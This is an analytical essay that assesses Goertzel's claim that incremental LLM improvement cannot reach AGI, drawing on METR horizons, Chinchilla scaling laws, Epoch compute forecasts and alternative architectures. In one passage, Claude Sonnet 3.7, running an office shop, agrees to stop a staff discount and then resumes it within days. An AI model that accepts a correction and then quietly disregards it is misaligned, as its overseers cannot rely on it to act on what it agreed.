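An agent with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so this horizon also doesn't mean that someone can safely leave the agent alone for two working days. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks, but its success rate falls below 80% once tasks take longer than about three hours.

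The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. In its original 2025 study, METR found that skilled contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as its maintainers did. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three hours. Much of the maintainers' advantage presumably comes from what they remember about the project, which is hardest for an agent with frozen weights and a few notes to build up.

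Even so, for a wide range of software tasks, the results refute Goertzel's claim that LLMs were "not capable of systematically pursuing complex goals over time in a complex environment". He thought this was partly because they lacked the right kinds of memory. Agents now often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They still run in much the same loop as AutoGPT, with an LLM choosing one action after another, so better models seem to have mattered more than a new architecture around them.

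His claim is harder to dismiss for goals that take months and have no clear measure of success. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model could save notes, because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and said it would stop. Within days it was offering discounts again. The shop lost money overall, though a later version with newer models and better tools mostly stopped doing so. The first attempt still shows that a system can acknowledge a mistake and later repeat it. METR's tasks rarely test for this, because most have a fixed goal, an automatic score and no other people involved.

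### Given goals and goals of one's own

Users supply the main goal of AutoGPT or a coding agent. Goertzel thought people acquire goals very differently. A person's goals grow out of their life so far and change as they develop, and even a goal they take on at work fits with other things they care about. He linked chatbots' failures in art and innovation to the lack of any such background.

Franklin and Graesser's definition doesn't capture this difference. It requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but a thermostat meets that requirement even though a person sets the temperature. A more useful question is how much of the goal a system can work out for itself.

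Agents routinely form intermediate goals. In Voyager, GPT-4 went further by choosing each new task based on what the player had and could already do. After finding some coal, for example, it might decide to make a furnace. But the developers had set the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran agents built on six leading models 18 times in all, with a lasting memory but no task. Some started projects and worked on them over many cycles, while others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, which suggests that their choices came from a general tendency acquired in training rather than from anything that had happened to them. The experiment was small, and telling a model to do whatever it wants is still an instruction. People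 also start life with tendencies they didn't choose, so the source of a goal may matter less than whether experience can change it.

Companies have little reason to build systems with goals of their own. They train models to do what users ask, and few customers would pay for an assistant that abandoned their task to pursue its own. The lack of self-formed goals in current products is therefore weak evidence that LLMs could not form them with different training.

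It is also unclear whether a human-capable AGI would need such goals. In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, rewards come from outside the agent, and an employee can be very capable while working only on what the employer wants. But some jobs require people to turn a vague aim, such as understanding a disease, into a series of worthwhile questions, and to change direction if a year of results suggests they should. METR's tasks don't measure this ability. It depends on the kind of memory that proved so hard to build in O'Neill's experiments, because a system can't use a year's work to revise a goal if it has kept only scattered notes.

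## Scaling and the compute that can be had

A larger network with frozen weights would still retain nothing from its conversations. For most of the other weaknesses of the 2023 models, the usual proposed remedy was a bigger model trained on more text. Goertzel's fourth premise is that this would not work with "realizable amounts of compute resources". Whether he is right depends on how much extra computation improves a model and how much computation will be available.

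### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. The loss is the logarithmic penalty from next-token prediction, averaged over tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

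Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens. The 1.69 would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training text grow. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP (arithmetic operations), because each token requires about two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

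DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Its reducible loss under the formula is 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.25. Training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the text takes 100 times the computation and halves the reducible loss to about 0.12. The last column of the table converts the loss to a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the right tokens.

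| Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Reducible loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.25 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.12 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.06 | 17.3% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 18.5% |

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula mainly for dividing a budget between size and text. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion tokens. It cost roughly as much to train as Chinchilla, yet its reducible loss by the formula is 0.30. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when

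$$\frac{0.34 \times 406.4}{N^{0.34}} = \frac{0.28 \times 410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if the two exponents are nearly equal, weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight leaves out the cost of running the finished model, so companies now often train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends.

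The formula's constants are doubtful. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that they did not fit Hoffmann's own data, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published values were rounded too heavily. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team ran fewer than 500. The formula put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion weights, well below what Hoffmann's other two methods suggested. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to a different collection of text and got 70 billion.

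Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the formula is 1.82 + 482/$N^{0.348}$ + 2,085/$D^{0.366}$. For Chinchilla it gives a reducible loss of 0.16, which falls to 0.07 with 100 times the computation. The amounts change, but a hundredfold increase still cuts the reducible loss by somewhat more than half.

Forecasting a much larger model is riskier than comparing two budgets. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the computation. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened.

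### From lower loss to new abilities

Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know which abilities it will have, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, so that its probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.99. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but the average loss falls by only 0.00002. Learning more surnames might lower the average by far more.

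In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. On MMLU, a test made up of multiple-choice exam questions, several families of models still scored no better than chance with that much compute but did much better by about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. These results gave people a reason to hope, or to fear, that an ability missing from GPT-4 would appear in a larger successor.

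Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. They found that over 92% of the reported cases of emergence in one large collection of tests came from two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

Their argument explains many of the jumps after the fact. It helps less with prediction, since a user who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right, and a developer can't tell from the loss alone at what size a particular skill becomes reliable. A defender of scaling therefore can't use a smooth curve to promise that a larger model will plan well. Goertzel faces a similar problem, because GPT-4's lack of an ability is poor evidence that a much larger model would lack it too.

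### Two missing numbers

Premise 4 compares the amount of computation people can obtain with the amount general intelligence would need. Goertzel gives a figure for neither, and as it stands the premise rests on intuition. He does offer a reason to think hardware is not the problem. Programs based on symbolic logic, such as automated theorem provers, ran on ordinary computers and could do kinds of mathematical reasoning that the chatbots of 2023 could not. He infers that the fault lay in the LLM's architecture. But this shows only that LLMs need more computation for such reasoning than symbolic programs do. It doesn't show that they need more than people can obtain, and LLMs have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

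Nobody can say with any confidence how much compute an AGI would need. In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra compared several ways of estimating it. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person has used about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of about 30. She put the computation in all the nervous systems of evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the first figure, and the model was still not an AGI by Goertzel's standard. The second figure is far beyond anything people could build soon. The two figures are 17 powers of ten apart, too wide a range to show whether the compute needed for AGI is within reach.

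OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outsiders estimate around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The most reliable estimates are for models whose makers disclose their size and data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so $6ND$ (six times parameters times tokens) gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Other estimates are much less reliable. Epoch AI inferred its figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure can't be used as evidence that more computation raises those scores.

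Epoch AI calculates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of September 2026, the largest training run with a known estimate was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. Some 2026 models are probably larger, but their makers have not released figures. A LessWrong forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

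### How large a run could be by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
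| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The last constraint is the time signals take to pass through the layers and between chips, which adding chips cannot remove. The study concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By Hoffmann's formula, such a run would cut the reducible loss to about a quarter of GPT-4's.

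Epoch expected power to run short first. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double that gain, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

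Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest sites of 2026, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026. That is far too little for a 6-gigawatt site, but Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year.

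A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in less than four years, in early 2029. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If training runs grow only that fast, they will reach that size in mid-2030.

Training compute may grow more slowly. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to stop adding to it around 2027. Larger data centres also take longer to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. Companies will increasingly have to commit money to a site before they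 know whether the previous generation of models has paid off.

Text could run out too. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public, human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. They expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would support a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 1,000 times GPT-4, while a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion. Epoch thought that images, video and audio might triple the supply. That would be just enough for the larger run if models learned as much from a token of video as from a token of text, which is doubtful. Text written by other models could make up the difference, but the study describes this as speculative.

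### Where the gains since 2023 came from

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models over several years. Success on harder tests counts for more, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The first seven figures below are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last is from its *Data Insights*.

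| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, including companies' efforts to do well on them. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

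In 2023, scaling mostly meant enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5, the best-known test of whether this still worked, used about ten times as much computation in pretraining as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher. But o1, a reasoning model released two months before GPT-4.5, scored higher still.

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its training took less than a twentieth of the computation estimated for GPT-4. Phi-4's index score of 130.8 is higher than GPT-4's, though their margins of error overlap. Larger models wrote much of Phi-4's training text, so the training figure leaves out some of the computation behind Phi-4.

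Until about September 2024, most LLMs used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that followed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models then allowed developers to cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with these methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough and says it varies between benchmarks.

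This explains why GPT-5 broke the pattern of OpenAI's earlier models. Each new GPT had used roughly 100 times the computation of the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch thinks it probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, problems to train on and time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model.

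The final training run is only part of the cost, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. Better algorithms therefore also depend partly on scale, since researchers need a lot of computation to find them.

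Finally, a model can use more computation for each answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 200-token reply and 100 times as much for a 20,000-token chain of thought. About 200 million such chains use as much computation as Chinchilla's training run, and a popular chatbot could produce that many quickly. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

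The last two sources are hard to separate in practice, because reinforcement learning also trains models to write longer chains of thought. Alibaba released one version of Qwen3-235B in April 2025 and another in July. Both have the same number of weights, but the later one had more training in reasoning and wrote longer chains of thought. It scored 145.3 on the index, against 139.3 for the earlier one.

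### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these newer sources will run out sooner than pretraining did. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, so each unit of computation teaches it much less. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer. He also thinks that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer chains of reasoning, which companies must pay for again with every answer. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

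Reinforcement learning could stay cheap only temporarily. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch mentions, it equals pretraining after eight months. After that, tripling it nearly triples the entire cost of training. In September 2025 Epoch expected reinforcement learning to reach this point within about a year. Another forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that unless AI becomes a huge commercial success, funding cannot keep up the present pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth in pretraining would then take until about 2050.

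One reply is that pretraining still works. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses the Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion weights, to estimate how much ten times more pretraining should help. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this estimate. But OpenAI trained it about two years after GPT-4 and presumably had better algorithms by then, so merely matching the estimate would be slightly disappointing.

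Epoch AI replies that companies kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly, so they have spare computing power. Its *AI in 2030* argues that growth in investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030, though investors might lose confidence, or chips and power might fall short.

Growth in the index had not slowed much by September 2026. The best score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and about 15 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models, although OpenAI released the first of these five months later. The slight slowdown since GPT-5 is well within the margins of error, and Ord's forecast is about the years after 2026 anyway.

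### How much of the gain was scale

The index allows a rough estimate of what pretraining alone contributed. Developers use much the same methods and text for all the models in one family, so most of the difference between a small model and a large one comes from size. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights took ten times the computation of the 7 billion version and scores 19 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 405 billion weights took about 50 times the computation and added 12 points, or 7 points for each tenfold increase.

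According to Epoch, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. By the two Llama estimates, tripling the training computation adds between 3 and 9 points, but o3 scored 21 points more than GPT-4. Larger training runs therefore explain less than half of that gain, perhaps only a sixth. The margins of error on individual models are around ten points, so this share is only a rough estimate. Even so, the main advances of 2024 and early 2025 evidently came from better methods, reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

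The same calculation doesn't work for 2026 because nobody outside the companies knows how large the newest models are. If the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP applied to GPT-6 Astra, scale would account for between 13 and 35 of the 40 points it gained over GPT-4.

The record up to o3 fits Goertzel's doubt that size alone would improve the models of 2023 much. But his premise also covers modest changes to how companies build and train them, and most of the progress in those two years came from broadly that kind of change or from letting models compute for longer. His conclusion depends more on how modest those changes were than on how many chips companies can buy.

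## Where incremental improvement ends and a new architecture begins

Goertzel's conclusion is about "incremental improvement" of LLMs. If he meant only making the models larger, he could be right even if companies reached AGI by training LLMs differently. If he meant any system built around an LLM, he was ruling out nearly everything the leading companies have built since.

### What Goertzel counts as an LLM

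Goertzel's own definition is close to the broader reading. His category of interactive LLMs includes chatbots, the front ends companies build for them, and models fine-tuned (trained a little further) for particular behaviour. It also includes systems containing very different software, such as Wolfram Alpha, as long as the LLM does most of the coordinating and the user interacts mainly with it.

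A system falls outside Goertzel's category if the LLM is one component among several and neither supplies most of the intelligence nor coordinates the other components. A future LLM with "radically novel" elements also falls outside it. His examples are training the transformer jointly with a large knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, and replacing backpropagation with a very different learning method. He admits that borderline cases could stretch the category until it meant nothing, but he saw none in 2023.

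Goertzel's rule about coordination follows from his view that LLMs have the wrong kind of knowledge representation to act as a "central hub" for other components. He draws on the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who suggested that modern human intelligence arose when the abilities for language and for making tools began to work together. Goertzel thinks this was possible because the cortex could form new representations that neither ability had needed on its own. Connecting an LLM to a logic engine and a robot controller would not produce such representations, so he expects the combination to keep the weaknesses of its parts.

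### Five upgrades, three years later

Goertzel also listed five changes that he thought could improve LLMs significantly without amounting to "a whole different way of doing AI".

| Upgrade | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Updating the weights as new data comes in | Some narrow products do this |
| External long-term memory | Common |
| Deciding during use when to read or write memory | Common in agents, which save and search notes |
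| Training to plan with outside tools | Common |
| A knowledge graph shared by the LLM and its tools | Possible, but leading agents mostly share information as text |

Companies have made the least progress on updating the weights. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, whose companies train models. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, O'Neill said the makers of Cursor test a new version of their model every five hours and release it only if it has improved.

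Doing the same for a single customer or task is harder. O'Neill said that hundreds of small updates with ordinary fine-tuning make a model lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why developers still train new ones from scratch.

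In Goertzel's music experiments, people had worked out how to combine the LLM with the search engine. Chameleon, a 2023 system in which an LLM chose its own tools, could handle only much simpler combinations. Goertzel wrote that if such a system could take a single request and build a complete app for finding background music for advertisements, it would be a step closer to human-capable AGI, at least in app design. He was unsure whether upgrades would be enough.

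They probably were. METR estimates that leading agents in early 2026 completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and his app looks easier than many of those. But developers have published many apps built around LLMs since 2023, so a modern agent would also have far more examples to follow than Chameleon had.

### Which side the newer systems are on

Reasoning models fit Goertzel's category. They are still mostly transformers trained with backpropagation, and ChatGPT's training already included reinforcement learning. The main changes are what developers reward and how much the model writes before it answers. Agents that use tools also fit, because the LLM chooses each action. So do systems with saved memory, which he listed among the modest upgrades.

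Reasoning models are a borderline case. Goertzel blamed several faults on training that rewards likely text, and the later training of reasoning models rewards correct answers instead, so they could be seen as a new kind of system. Kimi K3 is another borderline case because it uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. These changes matter, but they are much smaller than Goertzel's examples of radical novelty.

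A defender of his argument therefore faces a dilemma. If the newer systems are incremental improvements, incremental work overcame obstacles he thought would stop it. He had predicted that no variation on transformers would manage complex reasoning at the level of PhD research, and he expected that giving an LLM a human-like way of pursuing goals would soon require a broader architecture. If the newer systems are not incremental, his conclusion survives but becomes hard to test, because a defender can say after any future success that the system had a new architecture.

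His own wording supports treating them as incremental. This suggests he was a poor judge of which weaknesses incremental work could fix, so his confidence about the remaining ones should count for less. His conclusion could still be right, because a human-capable AGI has to match people in every major respect and current systems don't.

### Whether the remaining gaps are the important ones

The best reply on Goertzel's behalf is that LLMs have improved most where developers can supply abundant practice and check the results, while AGI depends on learning without such preparation. Patel (2025) made a version of this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn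 on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

Patel also defends critics who raise their standards as models improve. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that companies would spend trillions of dollars on models that could do the work of knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions a year. Companies spend far less, which suggests that models lack something older tests of intelligence did not measure.

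The argument about spending is good evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show what. Unreliability or the time it takes to reorganise work could keep companies from buying more. Patel's two outcomes also aren't the only possible ones, because a model with many prepared skills could do much of a job while learning the rest slowly.

Models might also learn on the job with frozen weights. According to Chiang's notes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers in-context learning more data-efficient than reinforcement learning and expects it to keep improving. If a model could make good use of a record of a year's work, it might not matter much that its weights stayed the same. In the undated essay *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Peter Voss rejects this route, saying that a model does not properly integrate what is in its context window and cannot reliably retrieve it, and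 that neither long contexts nor searches of stored documents update the model itself. Better models could overcome the retrieval problem, and the fact that the model itself isn't updated doesn't prove that it can't learn a job.

Choosing goals may be a deeper gap. O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target from research whose target nobody can specify in advance. His example of the second kind was the decision by Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, to train a model to predict huge amounts of text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. No existing score would have led a researcher to that idea. Millidge said that a self-improving AI system would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set another, without going off course.

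Goertzel listed updating weights during use among his modest upgrades, which creates a problem for his argument. If companies get such updating to work with backpropagation, they will have closed the most important remaining gap with what he called an incremental change. His defenders could make the argument testable by saying now where incremental improvement ends. They might predict, for example, that no system coordinated by a transformer trained with backpropagation will learn an unfamiliar office job over six months as well as a new employee does. A system that did so would prove them wrong, whatever anyone called its architecture.

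### Separating knowledge from inference

Goertzel's main alternatives include an LLM but don't centre on it. In March 2023 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his student Edward Hu proposed separating what a system knows about the world from the process that uses this knowledge to answer questions. An ordinary LLM uses the same weights for both. In Goertzel's reading, the LLM recognises patterns, another module looks for concise ideas behind them, and a reinforcement learner guides how both interact with the outside world.

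The module that looks for concise ideas follows the principle of minimum description length. Among possible hypotheses $H$ about some data $D$, it prefers the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of whatever information is still needed to reproduce the data. Take the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers. A list of them has 8,100 entries. The hypothesis that every sum is 109, which is the average, is very short but requires thousands of corrections. A short program for column addition needs no corrections, and it also works for three-digit numbers. A system that found this program would not have GPT-4's trouble with longer sums.

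Goertzel expects such a system to hallucinate less, generalise better and combine ideas at a more abstract level. He acknowledges that finding the shortest description has mostly proved intractable at scale, though nobody had tried it with GPT-4's resources. He also doubts whether the LLM's "huge, bloated compendium" of patterns would help the other module find concise ones.

Bengio's group has also developed generative flow networks, which learn to sample solutions in proportion to their reward. If one explanation earns 3 points and another earns 1, such a network should produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, whereas a system that maximises reward always produces the first. In late 2023 Hu, Bengio and colleagues used this method to fine-tune language models and reported that it could be an effective alternative to maximising reward. Their result covers only one part of the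 design, and the system still had an LLM at its centre. Bengio has since proposed a "Scientist AI" that keeps the separation, with one part that generates theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions.

### Hyperon's shared store

The hub of Goertzel's own system, OpenCog Hyperon, is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links that the system's reasoning and learning programs share. An LLM would sit in a separate "Neural Space". When the LLM produced a query in English, the system would translate it into Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, and search the Atomspace. Queries could also go from the Atomspace to the LLM.

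Goertzel also wants direct links between the two. In the Othello example, a node for square E6 could connect to the pattern of network activity that represents E6. To build such links for ordinary concepts like "cat", researchers would have to find the matching patterns, which is much harder than finding them for 64 squares.

The reasoning programs could also help train the LLM. Hyperon would translate the LLM's text into logic, draw conclusions from it, translate these back into English and add them to the LLM's training data, then repeat the process. This might make the LLM's knowledge more consistent, but logic can't correct a false premise. If the LLM supplied an invented fact, the system could derive more false statements from it and train the LLM on those too. Goertzel gives no test scores for the design, so readers can't use his account to compare Hyperon with the LLMs it is supposed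 to surpass.

### Predicting what matters in a scene

LeCun's alternative still relies on prediction but doesn't require the model to predict every detail. Suppose a camera films a car passing a tree on a windy day. No model can predict how each leaf will move, and trying wastes capacity. In the design LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, one network summarizes the present scene as a set of numbers, and another predicts the summary of the next scene. Because training compares summaries instead of pixels, they can leave out the leaves' movements and keep the car's. Developers also have to prevent the model from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction easy but useless. To plan, the system predicts the results of different actions and picks the actions that would bring it closest to the goal.

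In June 2025 Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model based on this design that learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories it had not trained in, and it picked up unfamiliar objects and placed them elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful physics from video with very little robot data, although these tasks are much simpler than a month of work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Meta also connected the model to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos. In this design, an LLM serves mainly as an interface that turns requests into goals and describes the results in words.

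### Combining networks with symbols

Neural-symbolic hybrids pair a network that suggests possibilities with a program that follows exact rules. Their best-known successes are in mathematics. In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, a language model proposed extra points or lines for a diagram and a symbolic program deduced what followed. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. That July, its successor and a related system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later, models that wrote proofs in ordinary language overtook the hybrids on this test, scoring 35.

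Ndea, which Chollet co-founded in 2025, uses networks to guide the search for short programs that explain a set of examples. Peter Voss promotes his company's hybrid as "the direct path to AGI", but his essay gives no results for it.

Hybrids also make Goertzel's border harder to apply. In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated the neural-symbolic approach, because they did better when they could run code. Under Goertzel's rule these systems are interactive LLMs, since the LLM decides when to run the code. Critics can't fairly call a system an LLM when it fails and a hybrid when it succeeds.

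### Who expects what

LeCun still rejected LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence in April 2026. Marcus wrote in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to* (30 November 2025) that AGI is achievable but that LLMs like ChatGPT won't get us there. Peter Voss, who took part in the discussions that led Goertzel to choose the term AGI, agrees with them.

Chollet's position has moved more than recent headlines suggest. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted his 2024 remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which he made before o3 did well on his test. In September 2026 his foundation described GPT-6 Astra's results as real progress in generalisation, though not as AGI.

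Some of the people who built the current systems also expect to need new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Seampoint's *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold*. In about March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier networks. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that LLMs are not enough. Altman's remark is weaker than that, because someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that AGI requires one.

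Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT. According to daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, he argued in a thread in autumn 2026 that skill at conversation is different from general intelligence. This is a criticism of training models for chat, and it doesn't rule out LLMs trained for other work. When Patel interviewed him in September, he said that weak judgement and poor self-checking still held models back. Yet he also thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three or four years, according to 张.

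Others expect the present approach to be enough. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in spring 2026 that the debate over text models was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in 2025 that the necessary breakthroughs had already happened (Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*). In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived".

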